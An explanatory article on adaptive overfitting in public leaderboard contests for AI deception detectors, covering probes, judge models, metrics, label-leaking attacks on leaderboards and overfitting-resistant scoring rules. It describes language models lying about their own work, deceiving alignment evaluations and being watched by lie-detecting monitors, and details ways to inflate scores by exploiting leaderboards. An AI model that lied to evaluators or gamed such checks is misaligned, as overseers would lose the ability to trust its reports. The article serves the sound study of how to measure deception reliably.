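# Adaptive overfitting in public competitions for AI deception detectors

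## Deception detectors, contests and the meaning of a score

A deception detector scores a language model's statement, or a transcript of its work, for how likely it is to be a lie. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, sometimes contradict knowledge they show elsewhere, and developers want a check that does not depend on trusting the model. In the summer of 2026, teams entered detectors in a public contest, Aletheia's Quest, whose leaderboard ranked entries repeatedly before the closing date.

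When a contest repeatedly ranks teams on the same hidden test data, each score gives a team a little information about that data. A team that keeps only the changes that raised its score ends up with a detector fitted partly to those particular examples, so the score overstates how well the detector would do on new ones. This is called adaptive overfitting, and statisticians knew about it long before deception detectors existed. How much it matters depends on what detectors do, what contests measure, and what else can make a score misleading.

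### What a detector takes in and puts out

A detector takes in a transcript of the user's messages, the model's replies and, if the model works as an agent, a record of the tools it used. It outputs a score, which is higher when a statement is more likely to be a lie. Any statement that scores at or above a set threshold counts as a lie.

A black-box detector uses only the model's text and its answers to further questions. A white-box detector also uses the model's output probabilities or its internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes to predict the next word from the input text.

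EleutherAI (2026), a research group that entered Aletheia's Quest, built its black-box detector around a second, smaller language model that judges the suspect model's reply in four passes. First, the judge answers the user's question from its own knowledge, without seeing the suspect's final reply. It then rewrites that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without persona, emphasis or hedging. In the last two passes, the judge assesses whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped between passes to cancel out any bias towards the first option. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a simpler judge. A strong model reads the transcript, including the suspect's written reasoning, and grades its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counted as a lie.

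The usual white-box detector is a probe, a small classifier, most often linear, that researchers train on a model's activations. EleutherAI builds its version from cases in which a model was instructed to lie. It averages the activations from the cases where the model lied, does the same for those where it stayed honest, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction w, and the score of a new reply with activations z is the dot product w · z. Much of the method's appeal is that it takes little compute. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Lies* that a linear probe needs one dot product per response and no extra run of the model. An entire entry can also fit in a small file. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* consists of standardisation statistics, a linear projection, an intercept and a threshold, which the team applied to activations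 from layer 23 of a nine-billion-parameter model.

### What counts as a lie

Training and testing a detector both require labelled statements, and labelling them requires a definition of lying. The rules in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and a belief as whatever the model asserts consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie. The definition originated with the philosopher Don Fallis, and the contest took it from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 labelled lies and honest answers from four models.

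Under this definition, a sincere mistake is not a lie, but a false report about the model's own work can be. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for teams to produce the contest's data, gives the example of a model that writes "I fixed the code, it runs now" after seeing the tests fail. The definition does not require an intent to mislead, though some researchers think it should.

To label lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for instance with a threat or an assigned role. An answer that contradicted the recorded belief became a candidate lie, and a judge model with full information about the case reviewed the candidates. The review changed about 25% of the labels.

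### The parts of a contest

Contestants start with development data, labelled examples that they may inspect and train on. While the contest runs, they can repeatedly submit entries to a public leaderboard, which ranks them on test data with hidden labels. The organisers score entries on a private test set only after the contest closes, and use those scores to decide the final places.

The best-known version of this design is used by Kaggle, which has hosted well over a thousand machine-learning competitions (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). Kaggle shuffles the test examples, splits them at random into a public and a private part, and releases all of them without labels. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set and cannot tell which examples belong to which part. The server scores each submission on both parts but shows only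 the public score until the competition ends.

Because the split is random, the public and private parts come from the same source, so a consistent fall from public to private score is evidence of adaptation. Aletheia's Quest instead based its final ranking on the average score over ten held-out datasets, separate from the two used for its leaderboard, so a fall from leaderboard to final score could have more than one cause.

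### Three metrics on ten statements

Suppose a judge grades ten statements from 0 to 10. The four lies get 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the six honest statements get 7, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

With the threshold at 8, the detector catches two of the four lies and passes all six honest statements. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that the detector flags as lies, here 0. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, here (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A detector that flags nothing would get six of the ten statements right, for a plain accuracy of 0.6, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, which is what random guessing scores on average.

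AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four lies and six honest statements make 24 pairs of one lie and one honest statement. The lies that scored 9 and 8 outrank all six honest statements, the lie that scored 6 outranks five, and the lie that scored 3 outranks three. The lie ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

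| Threshold | Lies caught | Honest statements flagged | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Real detectors can behave like the one in the last row. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe that ranked most lies above most honest answers on one dataset of Liars' Bench, with an AUROC of 0.936. Yet it flagged none of the dataset's 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions. In a milder case from EleutherAI's account of the contest, the organisers' baseline judge had an AUROC of 0.961 on one leaderboard dataset but a balanced accuracy of 0.821 on the same data.

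Hopkins and colleagues chose AUROC for a good reason, which is that a badly placed threshold can hide a detector's real ability to tell lies from honest statements. But a contest that ranks by AUROC does not test the threshold, and anyone who deploys the winning detector has to set one.

### Five ways a score can mislead

Let f be a detector, D the source from which the test statements come, and S the sample of n statements in the test set. A loss function charges the detector for its mistakes, say 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. L_S(f) is the average loss over the n statements in S, and L_D(f) is the expected loss on a new statement from D. Roelofs and colleagues define the adaptivity gap as

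L_D(f) − L_S(f).

A detector that errs on 10% of the test statements and would err on 14% of new ones has a gap of four percentage points. (Some papers subtract in the opposite order.) For AUROC, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, 1 − AUROC, can serve as the loss. Nobody can observe L_D(f) directly, but on Kaggle one can estimate the gap by subtracting the loss on the public part of the test set from the loss on the private part, provided that contestants adapted only to the public part.

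If a team finalizes its detector before learning anything about S, the gap is zero on average. Sampling noise means the gap is rarely zero in a given case, but the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it. In the toy example, leaving out the honest statement with grade 7 raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90. Larger samples reduce this noise. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on 10,000 examples at no more than one point either way. For 400 statements, the size of a leaderboard dataset in Aletheia's Quest, the interval can reach about five points either way.

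Picking the highest of many noisy scores biases the result upward. If twenty detectors each have a true accuracy of 80% and are each scored once on 400 statements, the standard error of each score is two points. If their errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will average nearly 84%, even though the detector that earned it is no better than the others. This bias comes from taking the top score as the winner's accuracy, and it occurs even if no team learns anything from the leaderboard.

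Adaptation to feedback adds to the bias, because scores shape what teams build next. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a closed feedback loop between practitioner and test set. A team might add a rule for replies that deny knowledge, see its score rise, keep the rule and build the next rule on it. The gain may be partly real and partly due to accidents of S, but the leaderboard shows only the total. Restricting the feedback does not reliably prevent this bias. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), simulated attackers on four language-model benchmarks saw little more than whether an entry improved on earlier ones. They still inflated the leading score and produced false winners, entries that came first on the test set but not on held-out data. Adaptive overfitting includes the bias from both picking and adaptation, since both come from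 choosing entries by their scores on the same data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was tested on and the data it later meets. Write D′ for the new source and S′ for a sample from it. Recht and colleagues split the change in loss into three parts, which with the signs used here read

L_S′(f) − L_S(f) = [L_D(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_D′(f) − L_D(f)] + [L_S′(f) − L_D′(f)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the second is the effect of the shift, and the third is sampling noise in the new test. If a contest draws its private test set from new sources, its organizers can observe only the sum of the three. For deception detectors, shift can dominate that sum. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie in their training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out of it, a drop that can be explained without adaptation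 to a leaderboard.

The remaining problem is that the labels may not measure lying at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives three ways this can happen. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions within a fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a later answer can contradict an earlier one and still be sincere.

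The concern applies directly to model organisms, which are models that researchers train or prompt to show a behaviour, such as lying, so they can study it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A high score on such data may show only that the detector recognises a trained reflex or a role the model is playing. Fresh test data will not expose the problem if the organisers label it the same way, so the adaptivity gap can be zero even when the score measures something other than deception.

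### Decisions that rest on a score

Alignment evaluations test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, but a model can pass them by deceiving its testers. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that a reliable detector would let developers trust the results. If a detector's score is inflated, developers may trust the results without good reason and treat the detector's failure to flag a deceptive model as a reason to release it.

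A detector can serve as a monitor on a deployed model, with an alarm threshold and someone who acts on the alarms. A developer who overrates the monitor may give the model more access, or assign fewer people to check its work, than the true catch rate justifies. Underestimating the false positive rate also does harm, particularly where lies are rare and false alarms can far outnumber real ones. The FAR.AI team consider it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard.

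Detectors can also influence what a model learns. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a scheme in which a detector screens a model's answers while people label them for training, and sends the suspicious ones to expensive, trusted reviewers. Lies that the detector misses go to ordinary labellers. If they prefer a lie to the honest answer, training rewards the deception.

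The more a decision relies on a detector, the less inflation in the detector's score it can tolerate. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, in which a detector is one auditing tool among many and a moderate signal is enough, from a strong hope, in which it supports claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A few points of inflation may matter little for the weak hope but can undermine the strong one. Cooney and colleagues also re-examined a well-known probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The error was unrelated to leaderboards, but it shows how many misses an inflated score can hide. Out of 1,000 deceptive responses, the reported rate implies at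 most 40 misses and the corrected rate implies 268.

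## How repeated scoring inflates a result

Fairly simple mathematics gives the size of the sampling noise in a test score, the bias from picking the highest score, and the further bias from adapting to feedback. The bias from adapting can grow far larger than the bias from picking.

### A detector fixed in advance

Let p be a detector's true accuracy, the share of new statements from the same source that it would judge correctly. Across possible test sets of n independent statements, its measured accuracy averages p, with a standard error of

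√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.85, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points on 400 statements and 0.7 points on 2,400. Balanced accuracy is noisier when one class is rare. If only 80 of the 400 statements are lies, and the detector judges 85% of each class correctly, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is 2.2 points, because half of the metric depends on 80 statements. AUROC is about as noisy. With 200 lies, 200 honest statements and a true AUROC of 0.85, a common approximation gives a standard error of 1.9 points.

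A standard error describes the typical miss. Hoeffding's inequality instead limits the chance of a large one. For a detector f fixed before anyone saw the test set S, and a loss between 0 and 1,

Pr(|L_S(f) − L_D(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

Now suppose that k detectors enter, all of them fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of k things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The chance that any of the k scores misses by more than ε is therefore at most 2k exp(−2ε²n), the form in which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply it to machine-learning competitions. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

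ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

On 400 statements, ε is 6.8 points for one detector, 10.2 for a hundred and 11.5 for a thousand. These margins are wide because they hold for any true accuracy and any dependence between the entries. Their slow growth matters more than their width. Going from a hundred entries to a thousand adds only 1.3 points, since k appears only inside a logarithm. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, note that the number of fixed entries that can be validly scored on a test set is almost exponential in n.

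The argument holds only if no detector depends on S. Once a team changes its detector in response to a score, the new detector depends on S, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

### The best of many entries

The margin above applies equally to errors in either direction, so it does not show how much the winner's score is inflated on average. That average is easy to calculate in a simple case.

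Suppose k detectors all have true accuracy p and their errors are independent. Each score is then roughly p + σZ, where σ is the standard error and Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The highest score exceeds p by σ times the largest of the k draws. Let M_k be the expected value of that largest draw. All k draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

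M_k = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density. The integral has no simple closed form for large k, but *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to evaluate integrals of this kind numerically. The expected excess of the winning score is σM_k.

| Entries (k) | M_k | Expected excess on 400 statements, p = 0.85 | Expected excess on 2,400 statements, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
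| 10 | 1.54 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.8 points | 2.4 points |

With a hundred entries and 400 statements, the winner would score about 89.5% in the competition but average 85% on new data. The 89.5% comes from a normal approximation, and the exact figure is slightly lower.

The same noise also affects which detector wins. If a detector with a true accuracy of 87% joins the hundred at 85%, it finishes first only about one time in ten on a test of 400 statements, because the best score among the others averages 89.5%. On 2,400 statements, it finishes first about six times in ten. A small test set therefore inflates the winning score and often puts a less accurate detector in first place.

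Finance has the same problem, and researchers there have a standard correction for it. *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for trading strategies, reports a median Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. It warns that the figure comes from a selected set and needs a discount. To estimate what luck alone would produce, it multiplies the spread of the ratios across trials by M_k, for which it gives the approximation

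M_k ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(ke)),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For k = 100 this comes to 2.53, close to the exact 2.51. A contest organiser could apply the same discount to a leaderboard, given the number of entries and their standard error.

Detectors that share a method tend to fail on the same statements, and these correlated errors inflate the top score less than independent errors would. A private test set does not remove this bias entirely. If the organisers score a hundred finalists on it and announce the highest result, that result is again the largest of a hundred noisy numbers. The private set gives an unbiased estimate only for an entry that someone chose without looking at the private results.

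### Combining entries by their scores

Besides choosing among finished detectors, a team can use leaderboard scores to learn about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt illustrate this with an extreme case, a contestant who has no detector.

The contestant submits k lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that scored above average, and takes a majority vote among them for each statement. The vote scores well on the public leaderboard but no better than chance on other statements.

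A list of n coin-toss guesses has an average accuracy of 1/2 and a standard error of 1/(2√n), which is 2.5 points for n = 400. About half of the lists score above 1/2. The upper half of a normal distribution has its mean √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors above the centre, so the kept lists have an average accuracy of 1/2 + δ, with

δ ≈ 0.4/√n.

For n = 400, a guess on a kept list is right with probability 0.52 rather than 0.50. The guesses were still made at random, but the contestant has discarded the lists that happened to disagree with the hidden labels.

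About k/2 lists take part in the vote. For any one statement, the number of right votes minus the number of wrong votes averages 2δ × k/2 = δk, and its standard deviation is about √(k/2). The majority is right when the difference is positive, which happens with probability

Φ(δk / √(k/2)) = Φ(0.56 √(k/n)) ≈ 1/2 + 0.23 √(k/n),

where the last step holds as long as k is well below n. The bias therefore grows as the square root of k/n. Each additional vote adds the same small lean towards the right answer, so the lean grows in proportion to k, while the noise in the vote grows only as √k. The √n in the denominator comes from δ, because a longer test set leaves less luck in each list.

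For k = 100 and n = 400, √(k/n) is 0.5 and the majority vote's public accuracy is about 61%, even though it has no skill. The best of the hundred random lists would score about 56%. With 400 submissions, the best single list reaches only 57%, while the majority vote reaches 71%. The bias from picking the best list grows roughly as √(log k), so it soon slows, but the bias from combining entries keeps growing.

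Blum and Hardt confirmed the effect in a simulation with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. Averaged over five repetitions, the contestant's public error kept falling with more submissions, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. Kaggle rounded scores to 0.00001, which was too fine to prevent this. The procedure still works when reported scores are off by up to about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels.

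Few contestants start with random guesses, but the same effect can inflate a good detector's score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) suggests treating n as the number of examples that remain hard to classify after the contestant has used everything else they know. A detector that is right on 280 of 400 statements and can only guess on the other 120 has an accuracy of 85%. If its team varies only those 120 guesses over a hundred submissions, the formula gives about 70% accuracy on them instead of 50%. The public score rises to about 91%, while the true accuracy stays at 85%.

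A contest that hides the test statements and accepts only programs is still vulnerable to this type of attack. Feldman and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need to see the test examples, because a program can assign an arbitrary but repeatable verdict to any input it receives.

Moritz Hardt also simulated how the method might have performed in a real competition, the Heritage Health Prize, which ran on Kaggle for two years with a prize pool of $3 million. Because the labels were positive numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, Hardt started from two candidate solutions and formed random mixtures that took each prediction from one or the other. He then combined the mixtures that scored better than the average of the two. Within 700 submissions, the simulated error fell from 0.462311 to 0.451868, enough to climb from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard. One real team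 had made 671 submissions, so 700 was a feasible number.

The result depends on plausible labels that Hardt reconstructed from information Kaggle had released, because he did not have the solution file. He cautioned against treating the figures as definitive. The public standings also did not affect the prize money. Still, the simulated contestant did not use the patient data, so none of the gain could have come from better predictions.

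### What AUROC and log-loss scores reveal

The majority vote exploits a slight statistical lean. A score can sometimes reveal individual labels with certainty, and how easily depends on the metric.

Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four test items. In a lie-detection version of it, a detector gives four statements the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the leaderboard reports an AUROC of exactly 0.75. With one lie and three honest statements, or the reverse, there would be three pairs of a lie and an honest statement, and the AUROC would be a multiple of one third. So there must be two of each, which makes four pairs, one of them in the wrong order. This is possible only if the statements scored 0.9 and 0.5 are lies and the other two are honest, so a competitor can work out every label from a single reported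 AUROC. An AUROC of 1 would have revealed less, because three different labelings are compatible with it.

On larger test sets, a contestant with an excellent detector can still be certain of a few labels. Whitehill considers a test set of 55 positive and 45 negative examples and a detector with an AUROC of 0.985. That makes 55 × 45 = 2,475 pairs of one positive and one negative example, and the detector ranks about 37 of them in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked examples were positive, at least 38 negative ones would rank above it, which is more than the 37 errors in total. All seven must therefore be negative, and by the same reasoning the 17 highest-ranked must be positive. The contestant has to know how many examples of each class the test set contains, but many organisers balance the classes or publish the proportions.

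Whitehill also proved that, for any fixed AUROC strictly between 0 and 1, the number of labelings compatible with it grows exponentially with the size of the test set, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. But *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) shows that a larger test set can have fewer compatible labelings. For an AUROC of 1387/1440, about 0.963, the number falls from 657,488 with 76 examples to 468,686 with 106, and a computer can check that many one by one. This is a special case, and it assumes that the contestant knows the AUROC as an exact fraction. Coarser reporting would leave many more labelings possible, so rounding offers some protection here, though it does little against the majority vote.

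Log-loss reveals much more about the labels. It is the negative logarithm of the probability an entry gave to the correct label, averaged over all examples. The contestant chooses the probabilities and so controls how much each example adds to the score. Suitable probabilities give every combination of labels a different score, just as every combination of a 1-gram, a 2-gram and a 4-gram weight has a different total. A single score can therefore identify the labels of a small group of examples.

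*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) demonstrated this in a Kaggle competition on cervical cancer screening. In the first stage, contestants could submit predictions up to five times a day, and the leaderboard reported their log-loss on all 512 test images without added noise. Whitehill used these scores to work out the labels. Because of limited numerical precision, each submission revealed only about six labels, but fewer than a hundred submissions were enough to recover all 512. Whitehill reached a log-loss of 0.00000 and 4th place out of 848 without training a classifier.

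The attack did not affect the prize because the organisers added new images for the second stage and based the final ranking on the full set, three quarters of which the leaderboard had never scored. Whitehill's entry, which gave every class equal probability on the unscored images, fell to 225th.

The choice of public metric in a lie-detection contest therefore affects how much information leaks through the scores. Log-loss rewards detectors whose probabilities are well calibrated, but an organiser who wants to reward calibration would do better to measure it on the private test set than to publish precise log-loss scores during the contest.

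### Limits on any scoring rule

An organiser can reduce the bias from repeated scoring by adding noise to the published scores or withholding some results. Theorists have worked out roughly how much such measures can help.

They study a general version of the problem. An organiser holds n examples from a source D, and an analyst asks for the average of some property over D, such as how often a given detector is right. The analyst may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. An answer is valid if it is close to the true average over D, regardless of the average over the n examples.

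Raw averages can fail after about n questions, as the majority vote shows. Efficient methods that add carefully chosen noise can answer about n² questions. Hardt and Ullman proved that no efficient method can answer more than about n³. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered that limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, so the best known methods are close to optimal.

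Both proofs construct an analyst who works out which examples the organiser holds. They draw on fingerprinting codes, which a publisher can use to mark each customer's copy of a film so that a pirated copy reveals who leaked it. The organiser's answers correspond to the pirated copy. If they are accurate, they reveal which examples were used to compute them. The analyst excludes each example once it is identified and continues until the organiser has too few left to answer accurately. Hardt and Ullman's version takes about n² questions to recover each example, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's codes recover nearly the whole sample with about n² questions in total.

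The results depend on two conditions. First, one-way functions must exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The proofs use encryption to stop the organiser from learning anything useful from the questions themselves. Second, the number of possible examples must far exceed any modest power of n, a condition that language model transcripts easily meet.

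Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, showed that the noise is essential against an analyst with unlimited computing power, who can make any deterministic method fail after roughly n questions, up to a logarithmic factor. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a deterministic method can do as well as a random one by extracting a few random bits from the data and stretching them with a cryptographic generator.

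These limits describe growth rates, so they don't show that a test set of n = 400 can safely take n² = 160,000 submissions. They also apply to an organiser who must answer every question accurately. Blum and Hardt's Ladder avoids them by answering fewer questions, reporting a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best.

### What the worst case implies for honest contestants

The attacks indicate the most that repeated scoring can inflate a public score. They show that a high public score alone cannot certify a detector, even with the contest's limit of a hundred submissions per team. A team trying to build a good detector may inflate its score far less than the attacks did.

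Lie detection is in one respect more exposed than most tasks, because it has only two labels. Acharya and Suresh (2019) showed in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* that, with k submissions, n test examples and m labels, the largest possible bias grows as √(k/(mn)) up to about n/m submissions and as k/n beyond that, ignoring logarithmic factors. Feldman and colleagues tested attacks on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 labels and 50,000 test images. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, although it started from a good model. On a two-label test set of the same size, the majority vote would gain about 7 points over guessing with as many submissions.

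Acharya and Suresh also found that the best attack can use submissions fixed in advance, and only the final entry needs to depend on the scores. A team can therefore overfit without reacting to each result. If it planned a hundred experiments, ran them all and looked at the leaderboard once, the entry it built by combining them could still carry nearly the full bias.

Researchers differ on how likely a team is to do this by accident. Hardt described the majority vote as natural enough for an analyst to run unwittingly. Feldman and colleagues note that their attack combines entries much as boosting, a standard technique for merging weak classifiers into a strong one, does. Contestants often blend their best entries at the end of a competition, and weighting the blend by public score is a mild form of the same thing. But Feldman and colleagues also think that effective attacks on tasks with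 many labels are too sophisticated for a well-meaning practitioner to carry out by accident.

An attack differs from honest work mostly in what the team submits. Random guesses differ on about half of the test set, so each score gives the team new information about the labels. Successive versions of a real detector agree on most statements, and the team usually has some reason, from theory or the development data, to expect a change to help. Both facts reduce what the team can learn about chance features of the test set. Blending a hundred unrelated detectors, with weights based on their leaderboard scores, would be much closer to the attack.

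Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, tried to model such differences mathematically. In one model, an analyst's memory of past results fades by a factor λ at each step. For a fixed λ below 1 and a suitable scoring method, the error grows only as the square root of log k, much as it would for entries fixed in advance. The error bound widens as memory lengthens and, leaving constants aside, is nearly five times as wide at λ = 0.9 as at 0.5, and more than twenty times as wide at 0.99. They reach a similar conclusion in a second model, where analysts give most weight to their earliest results.

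The fading-memory model may not fit a contest well, because a team can log every submission and blend the best of them at the end. The model fits better when a team compares each new version only with the last one. Blum and Hardt make a related point about teams that use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry is well above their previous best. These teams impose the Ladder's restriction on themselves, which may help explain why scores on reused test sets often remain reliable.

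The guarantees are also too loose to serve as estimates. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) reports that worst-case bounds for noisy scoring were often no better than those from simply using a separate part of the data for each question. The paper attributes this to the assumption of a hostile analyst, and describes the bounds as likely to be extremely pessimistic for ordinary work. An organiser who used them to set a submission limit would allow very few submissions.

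*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that machine-learning researchers published their test sets even though statistical theory prescribed locking them away. The benchmarks still worked, in that model rankings on one dataset largely carried over to others, but the accuracy figures did not carry over. A stable ranking may be enough for a detector contest that only has to find the most promising method, but anyone who has to set an alarm threshold also needs accurate error rates.

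## Scoring rules designed to resist overfitting

Contest platforms mostly protect public leaderboards by limiting submissions and rounding scores. Statisticians have proposed stricter rules, several of which come with proofs. All of these rules withhold some feedback from contestants, and the proofs usually require far more test data than a lie-detection contest has.

### Submission caps and rounded scores

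Kaggle mainly limits how often a team may submit and, to a lesser extent, how precisely it reports scores. A submission cap directly limits the bias from taking a majority vote over random guesses, which is about 0.23 √(k/n) for k submissions and n statements. To keep that bias below five points, an organiser could allow about 19 submissions on 400 statements, or about 113 on 2,400. The cap is equally strict for honest teams, and Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, object that it stops them from refining their models, which is the purpose of the leaderboard.

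Kaggle's rounding of scores to five digits does very little to prevent overfitting. Accuracy on 400 statements is always a multiple of 0.0025, so rounding it to the nearest 0.00001 changes nothing. Even where rounding does remove digits, the majority vote depends only on whether each list of guesses scored above or below one half. Blum and Hardt showed that the vote still works with errors of up to 1/√n, and Kaggle's rounding stays within that limit on any test set of up to ten billion examples. On 400 statements, 1/√n is five percentage points, and a leaderboard that rounded to the nearest five points would show detectors with accuracies of 83% and 87% as equal.

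### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size η and keeps one displayed error rate R for each team. L_S(f) is again the error rate of detector f on the test set S.

1. Before the first submission, set R₀ to infinity.
2. When the team submits its t-th detector f_t, compute L_S(f_t).
3. If L_S(f_t) < R_(t−1) − η, display L_S(f_t), rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new R_t.
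4. Otherwise, display R_(t−1) again.

Here is the rule with a step of two points and six made-up submissions on 400 statements.

| Submission | Measured error | Error needed for an update | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.75% | any | 22% |
| 2 | 20.50% | below 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 18.75% | below 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 16.50% | below 16% | 18% |
| 5 | 20.00% | below 16% | 18% |
| 6 | 15.25% | below 16% | 16% |

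The team cannot tell submission 4, its best up to then, from submission 5, which was worse than submission 3. An honest team loses useful information this way, but so does a contestant building a majority vote from random lists. That contestant soon stops seeing new scores, because few lists beat the best earlier one by a full step.

### What the Ladder guarantees

The Ladder does not try to estimate the accuracy of every entry. Blum and Hardt judge it by its leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point in the contest between the displayed error and the true error of the best detector submitted so far:

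max over t ≤ k of | min over i ≤ t of L_D(f_i) − R_t |,

where L_D is again the expected error on new statements.

The bound comes from counting the different score histories a team could see. If the team follows a fixed strategy, each new detector depends only on the scores displayed before it. With a step of η, the displayed error can fall only about 1/η times before it reaches zero. A whole history can therefore be recorded by listing the submissions at which the display changed and the new values. For k submissions, this takes at most (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits, or 144 bits for a hundred submissions and a step of 0.1. A leaderboard that reported all hundred scores on 400 statements could reveal up to 865 bits.

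A record of B bits can take at most 2^B forms, and each form leads to one detector. Every detector that the team might ever submit is therefore on a list of at most 2^B detectors, and that list does not depend on the test set. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to the whole list, just as they do to entries fixed in advance. The result is

Pr(leaderboard error at submission k > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1).

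A small step η lets the displayed score change often, which lengthens the list and raises the sampling error ε to roughly 1/√(ηn). A large step makes the displayed score coarse. The two errors balance when η³ is about 1/n, so the leaderboard error is on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the bias on an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √k.

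Blum and Hardt also proved that, with k entries scored on n examples, no rule can bring the leaderboard error below the order of √(log k / n), even if every entry is fixed in advance. Their proof considers k detectors, one of which is wrong slightly less than half the time, while the rest are wrong exactly half the time. A sufficiently accurate leaderboard would reveal the better detector, but no rule can identify it from n examples unless its advantage is at least of that order.

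On a test set of 400 statements, the upper bound guarantees almost nothing. With a hundred submissions and a 5% chance that the bound fails, it is tightest at a step of about 0.14, where it limits the leaderboard error to at most 0.45. If the leaderboard displayed an accuracy of 85%, the true accuracy of the team's best detector could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A step that large would also make the leaderboard useless, because a team with an error rate of 20% would see it rounded to 14% and would then need an error rate below zero for the next update.

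### Setting the margin with a paired test

Few organisers would know what step to choose, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it automatically. For each statement, the organiser takes the difference between the new entry's loss and that of the last entry that changed the displayed error. If s is the standard deviation of these differences, the new entry's error must be more than s/√n below the displayed error. If it is, the organiser displays the new error, rounded to the nearest 1/n.

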